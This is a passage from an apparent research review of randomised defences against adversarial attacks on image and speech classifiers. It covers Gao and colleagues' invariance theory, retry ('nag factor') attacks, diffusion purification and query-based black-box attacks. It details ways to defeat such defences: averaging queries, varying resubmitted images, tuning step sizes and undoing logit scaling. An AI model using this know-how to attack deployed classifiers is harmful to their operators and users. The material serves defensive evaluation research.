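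Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correct answers that survive the attack. With s = √(1 + σ²) and Φ for the normal distribution function, it is

- Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) without a defence or with voting,
- [Φ(−ε/s) + Φ((2 − ε)/s)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/s)] with untrained noise,
- Φ((1 − ε)/s) / Φ(1/s) after retraining.

The table gives these values for ε = 0.5 and σ² = 1. The last column is the surviving share multiplied by the accuracy without an attack. It follows from the formulas but is not a result from the paper.

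| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of correct answers that survive | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Untrained noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| After retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| After retraining, with voting | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The defence never increases the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack (last column). Adding noise without retraining lowers this share by eight points, and retraining and voting only recover the loss. Noise does raise the surviving share (third column), because it makes the classifier wrong about many vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, and these no longer count. Each improvement in accuracy reverses some of that rise.

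### What the theorem proves

The theorem covers every decision boundary between those of the first two defended classifiers. The classifier returns the sign of x + θ − k, and its invariance is how often this agrees with the sign of x. Gao and colleagues prove that as k moves from 0 to 1, invariance and clean accuracy both rise and the surviving share strictly falls. Voting then makes invariance perfect and lowers the surviving share to its value without a defence.

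The proof sets both ε and σ² to 1. In that case, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack is

½ · [ Φ((k − 1)/s) + Φ((1 − k)/s) ] = ½

for every k, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) is always 1. The surviving share is therefore just 50% divided by the clean accuracy. This gives 70.4% with untrained noise, 65.8% after retraining and 59.4% without a defence. The number of inputs that withstand the attack never changes, so the surviving share falls only because the classifier gets more clean inputs right.

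The theorem thus supports one of the paper's conclusions better than the other. Gao and colleagues write that random pre-processing adds no inherent robustness and that the apparent robustness results from errors, as happens in this example. They also call the result a trade-off, but a defender here gives up nothing by retraining. For budgets above 1, noise does leave more inputs correct under attack than no defence, but all the classifiers are then right less than half the time, and a classifier that always answers +1 would do better.

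The example is also one-dimensional, so the attacker's best move is always towards the other class, whatever the random draw. In more dimensions, randomness can help because different draws can have different weaknesses, as the two perpendicular classifiers did.

### Before and after retraining

Gao and colleagues tested real networks before and after retraining. To test BaRT, they applied up to six of its transformations in random order to Imagenette pictures and combined the network's predictions over 500 random draws by vote. Before retraining, a 200-step attack without EOT often failed. After 30 passes through the transformed training images, accuracy without an attack was above 90%, and the same attack succeeded almost every time. Much of the protection disappeared before the network had regained most of its accuracy.

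In the appendix's experiment on randomised smoothing with CIFAR-10, the attack was targeted at one chosen class and used 100 steps, with 20 draws per step, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
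| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before retraining, the networks in the lower rows are hardly more accurate than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes. A network that can no longer recognise the picture may give the same answer whatever the attacker does, so an attack success rate of 0% does not show that the defence works.

After retraining, the networks still resisted most of these targeted attacks at the three higher noise levels, unlike the networks with BaRT. In the one-dimensional example, voting led back to the undefended classifier. But training on noisy images changes the network, and averaging its answers over noise can move the boundaries between classes further from the images. The fixed-seed test by Lucas and colleagues showed that this benefit does not depend on keeping the random draws secret.

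Retraining also makes the attack easier to carry out. The perturbations pictured in the appendix are smoother for networks trained on stronger noise, which suggests cleaner gradients. Some of the rise in attack success may therefore come from the attack working better rather than from the classifier being weaker. Gao and colleagues used the same attack before and after retraining to compare the two networks, but this can't separate the two causes.

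### Agreement on clean images

The definition of invariance covers every input, including adversarial ones, but training enforces it only on randomly transformed training images. A network can therefore learn to classify a clean photograph correctly under every transformation, while its output for an adversarial image still changes depending on which transformation is drawn.

The network had learned to classify clean images despite the tuned chain of transformations, yet standard EOT mostly failed against it on Imagenette, and on CIFAR-10 it kept some accuracy even under the stronger attack. Invariance on clean images therefore doesn't guarantee that an ordinary attack will work, or that any attack will work completely.

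This matters most for networks that switch between separately trained blocks. Gao and colleagues studied only defences that transform the input, but they consider their findings "potentially generalizable to all stochastic defenses". Their evidence is the reruns of SAP and the discontinuous activations, the two defences that act on a network's internal signals. The SAP rerun probably tested a milder version of the defence, and the discontinuous activations aren't random.

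HRS partly meets the condition, because its training should make the paths mostly agree on clean images. But the argument also requires a single network that the attacker can target once the random part no longer matters. With random resizing, that network is the ordinary classifier behind the resizing step. HRS has no such network, because every path has its own combination of weights. This is consistent with the weak results of Wang and colleagues' fixed-path attack.

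The two perpendicular classifiers agree on the clean input, yet drawing one at random still helps. So we can't conclude from the invariance argument that HRS fails. Whether it fails depends on how many weaknesses its paths share.

### Replies from work on diffusion purification

DiffPure appeared in the same year. Gao and colleagues could not test it fully because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, so they applied their theory to it instead. In their theory, adding noise reduces invariance, and removing the noise with the diffusion model restores it, as retraining does in the example. A perfect purifier would therefore give no protection. They also warned that 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws were probably too few to test such a defence.

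The original evaluation did prove far too favourable, although Lee and Kim showed this mainly with a better gradient. The prediction of no protection has held up less well. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* objects that the account by Gao and colleagues lacks experimental support, and tests a purifier against attackers who know some or all of the random noise:

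| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during purification | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

An ordinary network has 0% accuracy at this budget, so the last row shows how much accuracy the purifier adds without any secret. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found 23.7% in a similar test and offers an explanation. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrinks the differences between neighbouring images to about a quarter of their size, so a perturbation has less effect on the classifier. Purifiers that shrink these differences more are also more robust. Gao and colleagues' theory doesn't account for this effect, which doesn't depend on randomness.

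The first paper attributes the remaining robustness to randomness and counts it as real, while the second calls it gradient masking. Which is right depends on the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the random draw can't run the attack in the last row, so 16.80% is a lower limit on the robustness left against them. But the noise gives real protection only if no single perturbation works on most draws.

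To test this, the first paper gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and averaged the gradients over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one made for a single known set. The paper concludes that randomness improves robustness even against a fully informed attacker, but the test used only a single FGSM step. A longer search might find a perturbation that works on many of the 128 sets.

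### Splitting the task into independent parts

Gao and colleagues want future defences to separate robustness from invariance. A network could, for example, vary its answers only on adversarial inputs. More concretely, they suggest splitting a task into independent parts, each enough for a good answer, and choosing among them at random. The parts could be patches of an image, data from different sensors, or models whose adversarial examples don't transfer to one another. The attacker would then have to fool all the parts at once.

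Their example from speech is keyword spotting, in which a voice assistant listens for a word such as "Alexa". The task can be divided by sound frequency. In *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report that their system makes adversarial activations harder to produce, a weaker claim than stopping them, and doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. They also tested it with sound played through the air to commercial voice assistants.

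Whether splitting an image helps depends on the kind of limit placed on the attacker's perturbation. Under a Euclidean limit ε, an attacker who has to change m separate parts equally can perturb each by only ε/√m, or ε/2 with four parts. Under a limit per pixel value, changing one patch doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change another. In the example of the two perpendicular classifiers, an attacker who could move the input by 1 along each axis would fool both classifiers by moving it by 1 along both. The usual limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel value, so cutting an image into patches doesn't force the attacker to divide the perturbation between them, and any benefit has to come from the models.

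DRIFT is close to this suggestion because its filters are trained to have different gradients. Guesmi and Shafique blame gradients that agree across random draws, rather than too little randomness. The two explanations overlap, since randomness disturbs PGD only if it makes the gradients disagree. But DRIFT's filters are much less independent than the separate models Gao and colleagues had in mind, because each filter adds only a small correction to the image and all of them feed the same classifier.

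## Attackers who may try again, and attackers with few queries

Randomness harms the defender most when an attacker can submit the same image many times. The image needs to work only once, so one that fools the randomised classifier on a few draws may be enough. Randomness helps the defender most when the attacker sees only the system's answers, because the noise makes an adversarial image harder to find.

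### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues use the term "nag factor" for the situation where an attacker may try again. The term comes from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Their attacker submits one image up to N times, sees only the label the model returns, and succeeds if the model misclassifies the image at least once. They assume that attempts take few resources and carry no risk.

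A randomised classifier that is right with probability p on each try survives all N tries with probability pᴺ. Lucas and colleagues compare this with a deterministic version of the same defence, which draws its random values once and keeps them. Let q be 1 if this version is right about the image and 0 if it is wrong. The inequality pᴺ ≤ q doesn't hold for every image, although they write that it is guaranteed. With p = 0.8, the stored draw has a one in five chance of getting the image wrong. If it does, q is 0, but the randomised classifier still survives ten tries 11% of the time.

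The inequality does hold on average, because the average of q over the possible stored draws is p, and pᴺ is never larger than p. If N is more than one and p lies between 0 and 1, pᴺ is smaller than p.

The table gives an attacker's chance of at least one success against a switching network with five channels, using an image that fools exactly one of them. In the last two rows, the attacker has the weights of all five channels, makes a separate image for each, and submits these in turn.

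| Defence | Attacker submits | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random channel each time | The same image | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| One stored channel, kept secret | The same image | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| New random channel each time | Five images in turn | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| One stored channel, kept secret | Five images in turn | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show the nag factor. The last two reverse the result, because one of the five images is certain to fool the stored channel. If the attacker knows which channel the defender stored, one try is enough. Lucas and colleagues' argument therefore applies to an attacker who repeats one image, but not to one who varies it.

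If an image fools the classifier on 1% of draws, an attacker who keeps submitting it has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 69 tries and a 95% chance within 299. Resubmitting doesn't help if the image fools no channel.

### Defences with the noise fixed

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether real defences need their randomness. For randomised smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, with no adversarial perturbation, and grouped the results into votes. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* similarly notes that its own classifier, which can refuse to answer, will probably reject a clean image at least once if someone submits it often enough.

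Fixing the noise made no difference under PGD once the vote covered about five copies, so Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness of smoothing to averaging over nearby points. However, fixing the noise removes the mathematical guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise could in theory tune an image to it.

An older defence that uses an energy-based model adds noise only at the start, and it gave almost the same result with fixed noise as with random noise.

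DiffPure did depend partly on the randomness of its noise. It kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when the noise was fully random. Rotating among three patterns worked as well as full randomness. Because the fixed pattern gave about three quarters of the accuracy of fully random noise, Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic removal of noise.

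The experiment doesn't explain the other 21 points. Fixing the noise may have made the attack easier to run, because PGD then works against the same function at every step. Or the random version may really be harder to fool, because an image tuned to one noise pattern fails on others.

The 88% is also far too high, since later attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 40%. In the stronger tests in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, a similar purifier kept only about a third of its robust accuracy when the attacker knew all the random noise it used.

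It is also unclear how much of the noise Lucas and colleagues held fixed. They describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random part, but the published method adds fresh noise at every step. In the later tests, revealing only the starting noise lowered DiffPure's robustness by less than two points. A second purifier, which adds no noise after the start, lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew the starting noise. If the fixed seed did not cover the later steps, the 67% version was still partly random.

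Describing purification as noise removal may also be misleading. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured the distance to the clean image during purification and found that purified images end up farther from it than the attacked images were.

### Easier tests without randomness

A deterministic version of a randomised defence is easier to evaluate, even if the defender deploys the random one. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to fix a single random draw and check that the attack succeeds. If it fails, the attack is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls.

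Lucas and colleagues add a brute-force check. They pick between one and six directions around an image, lay a grid over the permitted region in those directions, and classify every grid point. If the grid finds errors that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients. They tried this on the deterministic defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer. The grid found 95% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. If a defence used fresh randomness for each classification, classifying a grid point once would not settle whether it is adversarial.

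### Estimating a gradient from answers

An attacker without the weights can still send images to the system and read the score of each class. Let f(x) be the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so the attack succeeds when f falls below zero. To estimate the gradient, the attacker moves the image a small distance μ in a random direction u and compares the two answers:

g = u · [ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ

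The average of g over many directions approximates the gradient. The NES and Bandit attacks work this way. Other attacks search without estimating a gradient. The Square attack, for example, changes a square patch of the image and keeps the change if f falls.

Both kinds of attack depend on a small difference between two answers. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, and Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, disturb that difference by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every query. If ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and v₁ and v₂ are two independent draws, the estimate becomes

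g = u · [ f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂) ] / μ

Close to x, the network is roughly linear, and the fraction is then about

∇f·u + (ν/μ) · ∇f·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the signal the attacker wants. The second is an error, typically √2 · ν/μ times as large. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the error is 14 times the signal. The attacker would have to average about 200 pairs of answers to reduce the error to the size of the signal.

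The same noise hardly affects a white-box attacker, who computes the gradient directly. The gradient at x + νv is almost the same as at x, and the attacker does not divide by a tiny μ, which would magnify the difference.

Noise also disturbs attackers who see only the label, because they work close to the boundary between two classes, where a small shift can change the label. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 changed the label in about a quarter of the queries during four such attacks, but on only 2% of clean images.

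### How much the noise helps

Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on ImageNet with up to 20,000 queries per image. Adding noise of 0.01, which takes one line of code, lowered the attacks' average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0% and clean accuracy by less than one point. However, the researchers did not adapt the attacks to this defence.

The simplest adaptation is a larger step μ, which shrinks the error term. When Qin and colleagues set μ to 0.01, equal to the noise, NES succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. But if the step is too large, the network is no longer linear over that distance. Raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports both effects when the noise is added to a network's internal signals instead of its input.

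Qin and colleagues then tuned the step for each attack and let the attacker average up to ten answers. The table gives success rates on ImageNet with 10,000 queries per image and a change of at most 0.05 to each pixel value. The noise was 0.02 on the ordinary network and 0.05 on the adversarially trained one.

| | No defence | Noise | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.9% | 73.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% |
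| NES | 100% | 75.5% | 27.6% | 13.6% |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 46.4% | 58.4% | 19.0% |
| SignHunter, which estimates only signs | 97.0% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 36.8% |
| Square | 100% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 61.4% |

Noise alone gives little protection against Square, the best attack. Square still fooled the network on about 90% of images, and its successful attacks took 82 queries on average, compared with 77 without the defence. Noise helped more when combined with adversarial training, where it lowered Square's success rate by almost 23 points and clean accuracy by about three.

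### Is averaging worth the queries?

Averaging M answers makes the estimate more accurate but takes M times as many queries. A white-box attacker can average using only extra computation, but the provider can count and limit the queries of an attacker who relies on them.

Byun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only labels. With 10,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 89.2% of images without the defence and 22.7% against the noise. Repeating each query 20 times and taking the most common label raised the success rate against the noise to 46.6%, but used 200,000 queries per image. With 200,000 queries, the ordinary attack reached only 31.0%. Byun and colleagues stress that averaging does worse than the ordinary attack for the same number of queries, which was true at 10,000 but not at 200,000.

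They also argue that averaging cannot recover f exactly, because the network is not linear. Their example is xᵀx, whose average under noise is too high by a constant. But an attacker uses differences between answers, so the constant cancels out. The deployed system also classifies noisy images, so the attacker should be lowering the noisy average anyway.

The evidence on averaging is mixed for attacks that use scores. Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries in every case and found that averaging ten answers raised Square's success on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.9%. Averaging slightly lowered the success of NES on ImageNet because it left fewer queries for further steps.

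Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) limited Square to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 in *Random Logit Scaling*. Against noise of 0.01, the attack succeeded 56.8% of the time with one answer per step and 82.7% when it averaged ten. The mean number of queries per success rose from 48 to 1,829. In another of their tests, Square reached 89.8% without averaging when allowed 10,000 queries. Much of the gain attributed to averaging may therefore come from the extra queries, as Gao and colleagues found for white-box attacks.

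An attacker can also avoid most queries by using substitute models. Making a perturbation entirely on substitutes requires no answers from the target, so the noise cannot interfere with the process. Byun and colleagues tested a hybrid called Subspace Attack, which takes promising directions from local models and refines them with queries. Noise alone could not stop this attack, but noise combined with adversarial training reduced its success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

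### Changing only the scores

Several newer defences leave the image unchanged and alter the scores the model returns. They keep the top label, so they lose no accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the logits by a random number for each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. Averaging ten answers raised the Square attack's success rate against this version from 40.5% to 55.5%, a much smaller gain than against input noise.

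The adaptive test by Dashtbani and colleagues used only averaging, but a better attack may not need it. In their threat model, the system returns the scaled logits, and scaling doesn't change the ratio of the gaps between logits. For example, if the three highest logits are 8, 6 and 2, the gap between the first two is a third of the gap between the first and the third. Multiplying all three by 5 gives 40, 30 and 10, and the ratio is still one third. An attacker could therefore calculate this ratio from a single answer and try to push it to zero.

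Other designs drop the randomness. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) pass the gap between the top two scores through a function with many jumps, so that a lower reported gap may mean a better or a worse adversarial image. A version that chooses at random between the function's two branches performed almost the same, and they consider it easier to bypass. They also criticise the theory of Qin and colleagues because it gives an upper limit on how slowly an attack progresses, whereas showing that the noise protects anything would require a lower limit.

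Fu and colleagues tested their defence with four variants of Square, using 2,500 queries per ImageNet image. The most effective variant, which sometimes accepts a worse image, left 60.9% accuracy on one network. Without any defence, the same variant left 58.1% accuracy on that network, while ordinary Square left 1.6%. The 60.9% result therefore doesn't show that the defence is strong, because the variant barely works even on the undefended network.

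Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, adjust the model's scores so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. They argue that an attacker can average out random error but not a fixed bias. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of images against this defence, 80.5% against input noise and 99.4% without a defence.

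Their adaptive tests are less convincing. On an ImageNet transformer, the ordinary Square attack succeeded 33.8% of the time, but only 24.0% when it averaged ten answers and 30.1% when it reversed direction after getting stuck. Averaging was bound to do worse, because a deterministic system gives the same answer all ten times, so nine of the queries are wasted. An attacker who knows how the defence alters the scores would instead try to undo the alteration.

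None of these score-based defences protects against an attacker who uses only labels, because they don't change the labels. Label-only attacks usually take more queries, but in Byun and colleagues' test of an undefended network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 88.4% of ImageNet images with 10,000 queries.

### When attempts carry a risk

The nag factor depends on free retries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability c. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is

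s / ( s + (1 − s) · c )

For the image that fools one channel in five, s is 0.2. The attacker is certain to succeed eventually if failures have no consequences, but succeeds 71% of the time if one failure in ten leads to a block, and 20% of the time if every failure does. If every failure leads to a block, a randomised classifier is no worse on average than a deterministic one.

Query attacks are easier to notice than a few retries, because they send thousands of similar images. Some detectors store past queries and look for series of similar ones. Dashtbani and colleagues point out that averaging makes an attack easier to detect, and Fu and colleagues point out that detection limits the number of queries an attacker can make. Noise and detection therefore work well together, because an attack needs more queries to overcome the noise and is more likely to be detected if it makes them. But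 an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, and Qin and colleagues warn that keeping and searching a long history takes a lot of storage and computation.

A provider could also save the answer to each image and return it whenever the same image arrives, so that retrying doesn't produce a new random draw. The attacker would only have to change a few pixels to get a new draw, and *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that the altered image would very probably still work. The provider would then have to recognise near-copies as well as exact ones, as detectors of query attacks must.
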